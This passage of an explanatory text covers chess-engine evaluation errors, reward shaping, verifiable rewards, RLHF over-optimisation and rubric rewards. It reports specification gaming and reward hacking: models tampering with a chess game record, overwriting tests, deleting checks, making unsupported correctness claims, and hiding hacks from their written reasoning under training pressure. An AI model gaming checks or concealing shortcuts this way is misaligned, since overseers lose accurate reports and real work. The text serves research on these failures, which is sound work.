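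Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, found that Stockfish 15.1 made some simple errors when it played without search. In winning positions with a queen and rook against a lone pawn, it made a mistake only 0.26% of the time. The pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions Stockfish got wrong, compared with 58% of those it got right, and a human player would usually take it. The researchers had set the engine's rating to 2850, so some of these errors may come from that handicap.

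### Right moves that the network overrides

Leela's network sometimes gives the right move a high probability in its middle layers but a low one in its final output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* extracts move probabilities from each layer by switching off the later layers' contributions and passing that layer's activity to the policy output. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a rook with a capture on g4. This move had a probability of 88% in a middle layer and 61% just before the last layer, but only 12% in the final output, which ranked two safer rook moves above it.

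The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles of this kind and, using the same selection rules, 23,601 that the network solved. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the overridden puzzles, and the network's final choice was a quiet move in 68%. A middle layer could sometimes rank the right move first by luck, but the network's look-ahead also worked in these positions. The researchers examined puzzles where tests showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. In 30% of these, the right move lost first place when they cut one connection that carries information about a later move.

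The error is in the policy output. In 97.0% of the overridden puzzles, the value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy output's choice. In the example, it gave Black a 98% chance of winning after the capture and a 74% chance of losing after the policy output's first choice. Leela's search uses the value output, so it corrects most of these errors. The full engine found the right first move in 54% of the overridden puzzles with eight positions per search, and in 99% with 2,048.

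The training target didn't cause these errors either. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of them, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the right answer. They attribute the errors to the last layers, which learned from ordinary games to prefer safe moves. That preference is usually sensible but fails in these puzzles.

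To test this, the researchers calculated a change to the network's activity that would make it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, which they measured with a term from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation. Adding this change shortly before the final output recovered 71.7% of the overridden puzzles. They had chosen the strength of the change on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, where it gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

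This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. But with the change, the network also solved 34% of the puzzles in the separate set that no layer had solved, so the change did more than restore discarded moves. Puzzles tend to reward sacrifices, and a network with a weaker preference for safety will do better on them even where it had never found the answer. The last layer is also very useful in ordinary play, where the policy output was about 600 Elo weaker without it.

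### Repairing a formula and repairing a network

The Deep Blue team traced premature pawn exchanges to one bonus, and Berliner traced the blemish effect to a sudden step in a formula. With a handcrafted evaluation, a programmer can list the terms behind a bad score and change one without touching the rest.

Correcting one term can make the whole evaluation worse. Suppose a formula overrates attacks on the king by 0.4 pawns and underrates passed pawns by 0.4. In a position where White has both advantages, the errors cancel. Correcting only the first error makes the score for that position 0.4 too low. Other terms, and search thresholds that depend on the size of the score, may also have been adjusted to the old error. Stockfish's developers therefore tested even obvious corrections over thousands of games.

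A network has no separate king-safety term to edit, so its developers have to correct errors by changing its training data. In *Leela endgame training?*, Kappe describes a network that was trained only on endgames and scored drawn positions at about 2.5. One of its inputs counts the half-moves towards a draw under the fifty-move rule. Kappe set this counter to a random value between 0 and 99 in 10% of the starting positions, and the scores fell to about 0.2. These are one developer's rough figures, but the repair did not require knowing which of the network's weights were wrong.

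Developers can also give the network new inputs, as Stockfish's developers did with threats, or train it for longer. An early version of the network that Haque and colleagues tested made more than two million mistakes in the same four-piece endings, 43 times as many as the later version. Longer training reduces errors in general, but developers can't choose which errors it removes.

Training on known failures can also leave the underlying weakness in place. The best evidence comes from Go, where Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). These programs didn't play Go well, but they won over 97% of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Versions of KataGo trained to resist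 the attack still had the same weakness.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations of the same strategy. The results show that a network can resist known attacks without having learned a general defense. Neither paper tested a chess engine, and chess networks may be harder to exploit.

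Programmers could read a formula to explain its errors and make narrow corrections, but reading it didn't show them the right weights or every position it would misjudge. They often discovered its errors by watching the program lose. Some errors, such as overrated fortresses, remained even after programmers understood them. Others weren't worth fixing. For example, Martin and colleagues could have made Stockfish's move order the same in mirrored positions, but they concluded that this would slow the program down without making it play better.

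## Hand-written rewards for AI systems

A handcrafted chess evaluation could misjudge positions without changing what counted as a win. A bonus for rooks on open files could make a program play worse, but no programmer would have accepted a new version just because it got more rooks onto open files. Designers of other AI systems have often put heuristics like this into the reward, a practice called *reward shaping*. The heuristics then become part of what the system is trained to achieve.

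Designers usually add hand-written rewards to speed up learning. A program that gets no reward until the game ends has to work out which of its forty moves mattered, while a reward for each capture gives it immediate feedback.

### Paying for captures

Suppose a chess program gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, plus 0.1 for each pawn's worth of material it captures. It can checkmate immediately, or it can take a queen and a rook and then allow a draw. The checkmate earns 1.0. The queen and rook are worth 14 pawns, so the draw earns 1.4, and a program that maximises this reward will choose the draw. It would also choose to take 21 pawns' worth of material and lose rather than checkmate immediately, because the loss earns 2.1 − 1 = 1.1.

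In most games the program could both take pieces and win, so the mistake might go unnoticed for a long time. But it would learn some strange things. Capturing an enemy pawn is worth 0.1, but capturing it after it becomes a queen is worth 0.9, so the program could get more reward by helping its opponent promote.

A smaller bonus reduces the problem without removing it. At 0.005 per pawn, capturing every enemy piece adds only about 0.5, even if all eight enemy pawns have been promoted to queens, so no draw can beat a win. But the program will still give up winning chances for material. A certain win with no captures earns 1, while a line that captures a queen and then wins 96% of the time and draws otherwise earns an average of 0.96 + 0.045 = 1.005.

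Rewarding an advantage on every move is worse. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls this direct shaping and contrasts it with rewarding only improvements. If a program got 0.9 for each move on which it was a queen ahead, it would earn more reward by waiting two moves than by winning, so it would delay checkmate for as long as the rules allowed. A program that was a queen behind would lose 0.9 per move, so it would try to get checkmated at once, much like the patient in Berliner's suicide construction.

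### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Let $s$ be the current state (in chess, the position) and $s'$ the next one. Let $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, be a number from 0 to 1 that says how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$, called a *potential*, that gives every state a number, and adds to each step the bonus

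$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding this bonus provably does not change which policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal.

For a game that ends, the proof takes one line. If the states are $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Set the potential to 0 when the game is over, and the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the game started, so every way of playing from there gains or loses the same amount. Averaging over the opponent's replies or over dice doesn't change this, and the ranking of policies stays the same. In tasks that never end, $\gamma$ has to be below 1, and then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to nothing as long as $\Phi$ is bounded.

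Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, gives the general proof in terms of single actions. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward expected after action $a$ in state $s$, the bonus turns it into

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount of value, so the best action remains the best. The equation holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

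For the chess program, let $\Phi$ be 0.1 times its lead in material, in pawns, and let $\gamma$ be 1. Suppose material is level at the start and the program loses nothing:

| Line | Bonus for captures | Bonus on the last step | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate at once | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Take a queen and a rook, then draw | +1.4 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |

The program still gets 1.4 for its captures immediately, but that amount is deducted when the game ends. A designer can easily leave out this deduction, thinking it enough to subtract the program's own losses from its captures. That subtraction makes the bonus a difference of potentials during play, but if the final lead stays in the total, the draw again earns 1.4.

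### What the theorem requires

With $\gamma = 1$, Klassen requires that every policy eventually reach an end state that it can't leave and that gives no further reward, and that the potential there be 0. Chess meets the first condition because its rules bring every game to an end. In the second, 0 could be replaced by any number that is the same for every ending, because adding a constant to $\Phi$ doesn't change the differences in potential between states.

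The potential must also depend only on the state. A bonus that didn't meet this condition caused a well-known failure. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states in which each step gives a reward of −1 and each step to the right adds a bonus of 3. One step right and one step back then gives 2 − 1 = +1, and the program can repeat this forever. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each state to the right, the step back also loses 3. The round trip then gives 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no bonus.

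Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, the only safe changes to the rewards are adding a bonus based on a potential and multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Some other bonuses are harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know enough about the task to show it.

A discount factor below 1 can itself change the objective. At 0.99 per move, a certain win 100 moves away is worth only 0.37 as much as an immediate win, so the program would choose an immediate 50% chance of winning, with a draw otherwise. Adding a potential doesn't correct this, because by the theorem it leaves the optimal choice unchanged.

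The theorem also does not cover what a program will have learned after a limited amount of training. With a badly chosen potential, the program could spend most of that training pursuing the wrong things, even though the optimal policy is unchanged.

### Where a chess evaluation belongs

The most helpful potential would be the true value of each state under optimal play. By the equation above, the best action in every state would then be worth 0 and any mistake less than 0, so the program could detect its mistakes immediately. Nobody knows the true values in a hard task, but an approximation helps. In one experiment that Klassen describes, a program crosses a grid to the opposite corner and receives a reward of −1 for each step, and each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. A reasonable estimate of a square's value is minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues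 report that potentials like this one can shorten learning substantially.

In chess, Shannon's formula could serve as the potential if it were converted to expected results and set to 0 at the end of the game. This would not change the best way to play, though errors in the formula would slow training.

The same knowledge can also enter training without a bonus. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial value estimates come from the potential makes the same updates throughout learning as one that gets the bonus. KnightCap used roughly this kind of initialization when it started with ordinary piece values and learned the rest from games. The proof doesn't strictly cover KnightCap, which adjusted shared weights instead of keeping a separate estimate for every action in every position. But whether the value of a knight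 enters through a bonus or through initial estimates, it is a first guess that experience can correct.

### Contempt

Game programmers seldom rewarded anything besides the result. Samuel's checkers program came close to being an exception, since it learned largely by predicting changes in piece advantage, but the results of actual games determined which version was kept. The main exception in chess is *contempt*, a setting, present in Deep Blue, that changes the value of a draw.

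Suppose a program can repeat the position for a draw or play a line that wins 30% of the time, draws 35% and loses 35%. With a draw worth 0, the line is worth 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05, and the program should repeat. With contempt of 0.1, a draw counts as −0.1. The line is now worth

$$0.30 - 0.1 \times 0.35 - 0.35 = -0.085$$

and the program plays on, although it will do slightly worse on average.

Contempt is meant to change the program's choices, and it changes the rewards for different results by different amounts, which no potential could do. If a player needs a win in the last round to take the tournament, a draw is worth little more than a loss, so contempt describes the objective better than the usual scoring does.

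Programmers also use contempt to correct the evaluation for a weaker opponent. The percentages above might hold against an equal opponent, but a weaker one would lose more often, so the line is better than the evaluation suggests. Lowering the value of a draw partly makes up for this error. Hyatt's penalty for blocked pawns is a similar correction. An evaluation that took the opponent's strength into account would make this use of contempt unnecessary, but a program that plays for a win in the last round would need contempt even with a perfect estimate.

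### Changing the record of the game

A reward without heuristics can still go wrong if the system can alter the record of success. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues told reasoning models (language models trained to work through problems in writing before answering) to beat a strong chess engine. Some models sometimes tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine.

This is *specification gaming*, which means meeting the written objective in a way its author did not intend. When it involves a reward, researchers usually call it reward hacking. The models were following an instruction and weren't trained to win at chess, so the experiment doesn't show that they learned to tamper from a reward for winning.

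Stockfish has the same objective, but it can only return a move, and a separate program applies the rules, so it has to win the game to get a recorded win. A model that can also run commands on the computer may be able to change the record directly, and then the record is only a proxy for the result.

### Rewards from checkable answers

Much recent training of language models uses a reward much like the result of a chess game. The model gets a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests, and a program called a *verifier* checks its output. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

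In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training compares each reward $R_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answers get +1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

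Hand-written rewards can work very well. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that training its model R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for using the required format raised the share of problems it solved on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. As with AlphaZero, nobody had to specify which methods were good.

The comparison with chess fails at verification, because the rules of chess decide every finished game correctly, while a set of tests checks only some of what a program is supposed to do. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and the tests use the pairs 2 and 5, then 7 and 1. A function that returns 5 for the first pair, 7 for the second, and nothing for any other input passes both tests. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) names two verifier defects of this sort: running only tests that the model can see, and accepting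 printed output as evidence that the code works.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists cruder methods from earlier studies, in which models overwrote the tests, deleted checks, replaced the scoring function or ended the program early. These models interfered with the judge, as the models in the chess experiment did. The paper itself studies reasoning tasks, where a model can avoid the work without interfering with the judge.

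Its tasks ask for a general rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Suppose boxes A, B and C are positive and each contains a red ball, while D and E are negative and don't. "The box contains a red ball" is the intended rule, but "the box is A, B or C" also satisfies the verifier. One way to tell the two rules apart is to rename the boxes, which leaves the problem's logic unchanged. The first rule still works and the second fails. This test resembles the consistency checks on Leela.

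### Why more training doesn't remove the hacks

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies a task in which an answer is correct only if every replacement in a series is right, but the verifier checks only the last pair. Every correct answer passes, but many incorrect ones also pass and receive the same reward.

Suppose that one of eight answers is correct, three are hacks that get only the last pair right, and four fail. The average reward is 0.5, so the formula for $A_i$ gives +1 to the correct answer and to each hack, and −1 to each failure. In total, the hacks get three times as much reinforcement as the correct answer. Once all eight answers pass, every $A_i$ is 0 and training on that problem stops, even if some of them are hacks. More samples don't help, because the verifier makes the same mistake each time, like the teacher's systematic error $b$ in the training of chess networks.

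Some reward functions also reward claims that the verifier can't check. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model can get a reward by declaring, without proof, that a conclusion follows or that a piece of code is correct, even if the claim is false. The model's alternative is to refute the claim, which takes work. For code, it has to find an input on which the program and a correct reference program give different results.

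Suppose a model receives a reward of 0.3 for claiming without support that a program is correct and 1 for giving a valid counterexample (these values are made up). If it can find a counterexample for 20% of faulty programs, it averages 0.2 on those programs by looking for one and 0.3 by calling them correct, so the reward favours the false claim. If its success rate rises to 40%, looking for a counterexample averages 0.4 and becomes the better choice. But the model may learn to make the false claim before it reaches that rate, and once it stops looking for counterexamples, it gets no practice at finding them.

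*Honesty Is a Race* cites work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable systems exploited a badly specified reward more, and their behaviour changed abruptly at certain levels of ability. It also cites Zhong and colleagues, who gave coding agents impossible tasks and found that the agents often exploited the tests.

Adding a potential can't fix any of these problems. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, so if gaming the tests is the best policy under the original reward, it is still the best policy with the bonus added. The designer has to correct the reward itself.

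One way to find a verifier's mistakes before training a model is to *fuzz* the verifier, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* proposes. Fuzzing means feeding the verifier many faulty answers and recording which ones it accepts. Each accepted answer reveals a specific defect that someone can fix. Fuzzing has the same limit as Fishtest, which can only measure the features somebody thought of. A model in training may produce millions of answers, and some will be unlike anything the fuzzer tried.

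### Penalising what a model writes

Designers can also add a penalty for gaming, but they need a way to detect it. Reasoning models often mention a shortcut in their written reasoning before taking it, so the reasoning is an obvious place to look.

To estimate the effect of training that puts pressure on the written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

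| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who looked only at the first row would have thought the model was hacking less.

The 61% also overstates how many shortcuts the model stopped mentioning. If hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, then 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because a suspicious feature in a solution isn't always a hack. But it suggests that the model mostly used fewer of the telltale terms and took additional shortcuts without mentioning them, and that it gave up few of the shortcuts it had been discussing.

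Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The increase in hacking may have had a different cause, since training against a flawed verifier can increase hacking even without that pressure.

Developers read a model's reasoning partly to find out which shortcuts it is taking. By the end of this run, they would have missed more than a third of the hacks if they had relied on the reasoning alone.

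## Rewards learned from human judgements

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but nobody has written one that reliably tells a good summary from a bad one. People can often pick the better of two answers without being able to state their rule, much as Browne and Euwe could see that White had more space. Developers therefore collect many such choices, fit a network to them and use its output as the reward. They call the network a *reward model* and the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

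### From choices to a reward

Let $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ be the rewards that the network gives two outputs. The usual assumption is that a person prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If $r(A)$ is 2 and $r(B)$ is 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that the person picks A is 0.73. Training reduces the penalty $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31, and training raises $r(A)$ and lowers $r(B)$ in proportion to 0.27. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and training lowers $r(A)$ and raises $r(B)$ in proportion to 0.73. Over many such pairs, the corrections balance when people pick A 73% of the time.

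*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this formula to Elo. The two use the same curve in different units, so a reward difference of 1 corresponds to a lead of 174 Elo points. The reward model in effect rates each output based on people's choices instead of game results.

The formula is also close to Tesauro's comparison training. The main difference is that when the network scores the chosen option five points below the alternative, comparison training barely adjusts the network, while the logarithmic penalty corrects it at nearly full strength. A careless click can therefore badly distort the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability becomes $0.9\,\sigma(x) + 0.05$, which reduces the correction at $x = -5$ to about a ninth.

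A more important difference is that the Deep Thought team could check their fit against game results, which showed that closer agreement with grandmasters wasn't improving the program's play. If people tend to prefer confident answers to correct ones, a reward model will learn that preference, and further choices by the same people won't reveal the mistake. The fitted function also supplies the reward, not just an evaluation, so its mistakes change what the system is trained to do.

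### Backflips and endless rallies

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a program learning to control a simulated robot or play an Atari game. While the program learned to maximise the current reward model, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model was refitted to all the comparisons so far.

Most of these tasks had a known reward, which the researchers hid from the program and used only to check the results. On eight robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The program did less well on the Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons. It never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which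 they had no reward function.

The method failed when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early comparisons, and the program later behaved in ways that nobody had judged.

Collecting new comparisons during training largely prevented this. KnightCap and AlphaZero also kept learning from new games, but the rules determined the results of those games, so nobody had to be paid to judge them. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing in an Atari run.

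### Measuring over-optimisation

A reward model can be a good guide early in a training run and a bad one later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores the gold model gave its answers.

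They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$, has the language model write $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities of the outputs have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-$n$ it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score followed these curves:

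$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, picking from about 150 answers gives the largest true gain, which is 1. Picking from 60,000 would raise the learned reward further but lower the true gain to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they tested it up to 60,000.

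Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, and its gold score peaked at about the same distance from the original model. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping early, in that it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

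The gold model always gives the same answer to the same question, so the experiment leaves out human inconsistency. Real judges may also make errors that the gold model doesn't, because it is a network of the same type as the models it trained.

### Why the true score falls

The optimizer's curse alone would make the learned reward too optimistic without making the true score fall. Gao and colleagues prove this for a reward $\hat X$ that equals the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. If both have an average of 0, then

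$$E[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the true scores and the errors have equal variances, an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3, so more optimisation still helps. The true score falls only if the errors are especially large or favourable among the unusual outputs that optimisation finds.

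An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen. A model gives one of three answers, A, B or C, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It starts by giving C only 2% of the time. Let the learned rewards be 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64 (these are made up), so the reward model wrongly puts C first. Training maximises the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, and a smaller $\lambda$ lets the model move further:

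| Penalty λ | A | B | C | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Training first replaces B with A, which is a real improvement, and then replaces A with C. Testing the reward model before this training would have given little warning, because it would have correctly ranked 92% of random pairs of different answers from the original model.

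Not every imperfect reward produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error shared equally by every output does no harm, as with chess moves. It also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that the true score can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

### More recent findings and remedies

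Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods train the language model directly on people's choices, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits their results too. The paper measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. Judges are known to favour longer answers, but correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline in quality can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

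The survey also covers the remedy that worked in Pong, which was to retrain the reward model on new human feedback. Retraining slows over-optimisation, but each further round helps less.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a reward model that adapts to changes in the language model's internal activity. The paper describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept apologising to earn the extra reward until training collapsed. The language model's internal activity for the same answer changed considerably during training, and the researchers use this change as a signal that a fixed reward model doesn't receive.

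Another approach treats the learned reward as uncertain. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a range of possible rewards near the learned one, so that the policy depends less on any single estimate. According to the paper, optimisation changes which answers the reward model must score, so accuracy on the original answers isn't enough. The paper also cites a 2022 example of what a learned reward can achieve, in which human raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with a learned reward to one with 175 billion that had no comparable training.

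### DeepSeek-R1's choice of rewards

DeepSeek avoided learned rewards where it had an alternative, so it trained R1-Zero only on rewards that a program could check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the training process.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It was also limited in writing and open-ended questions, which no rule can mark. For R1 itself, DeepSeek kept the rules for mathematics, programming and logic and added two learned rewards for other requests:

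| | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 66,000 pairs of answers | 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe |
| What it learns | Which of two answers is better | Whether a single answer is safe |
| What it reads | Only the final answer, without the reasoning | The reasoning and the answer |

The helpfulness judgements came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, not from people. DeepSeek had it compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, then averaged the results and kept only the clear preferences. DeepSeek also made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model couldn't learn to favour long ones.

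Even with these precautions, DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. When it used the helpfulness reward for longer, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces programming problems fell. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern, but DeepSeek's check was whether programs worked.

The final stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, from 75.6 to 92.3. Its results in mathematics and programming also rose, mostly by less. But a language model grades ArenaHard, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect its training preferences. Some of the ArenaHard gain may therefore come from R1 learning to write answers that such a grader scores highly. DeepSeek regards how to reward writing and similar tasks as an open problem.

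### Written criteria and a model judge

Developers can also write a list of what a good answer should contain, called a *rubric*, and have a language model check answers against it. Some start from general principles instead. QA-LIGN, for example, breaks a model's written constitution into questions that a judge can answer.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use the formula

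$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. A problem with a single checkable answer is the special case of one criterion. In general, though, this is a handcrafted evaluation much like Shannon's, except that a language model detects the features. The researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

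As in chess, the weights determine how much of one thing makes up for the lack of another. Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric has one criterion of each kind: the answer should recommend emergency care (essential), list warning signs (important), use plain language (optional) and not suggest unproven remedies (pitfall). An answer that leaves out emergency care but meets the other three criteria scores 1.9 out of 2.9. An answer that recommends emergency care and suggests no unproven remedies, but fails the other two criteria, also scores 1.9. The two answers receive the same reward, although most doctors would not consider them equally good.

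Gunjal and colleagues got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. They trained a model on medical questions with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
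| Rubric by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a language model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise. The main HealthBench comparisons used the same judge, GPT-4o mini, for training and testing, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that judge scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is better evidence because the answers are known. Training with rubrics gave a relative improvement of up to 7% on that test over training with the judge's unaided scores.

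*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when training continues. GPT-4o mini was the training judge, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by over 21 points. A fixed difference in strictness couldn't make one score fall while the other rises, though the stronger judge's errors might change as the answers change. The researchers also found that the answers had become more uniform and template-like, which supports their view that the model was exploiting the rubric.

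Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no single shortcut always pays. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

| Questions | Criteria left out | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
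| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

This slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On the science questions, stopping the ordinary training near its peak would have been about 10 points better than continuing with half the criteria left out. But finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much.

A better judge wouldn't fix a rubric that gives points for the wrong things. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that could earn separate points for searching a lot, using the right format and including citations that looked well supported. Its reward rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining checkable answers for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

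### When experts disagree

All these methods need a judge who can recognise the better answer. Even experts find this hard when the answers are plans for AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten safety researchers score 135 proposals written by a language model, with four researchers scoring each one. At first, two researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

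The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. After the discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs with a clear gap in one confident researcher's scores. They estimate that other experts would match these labels 77% of the time. A more common measure of agreement gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

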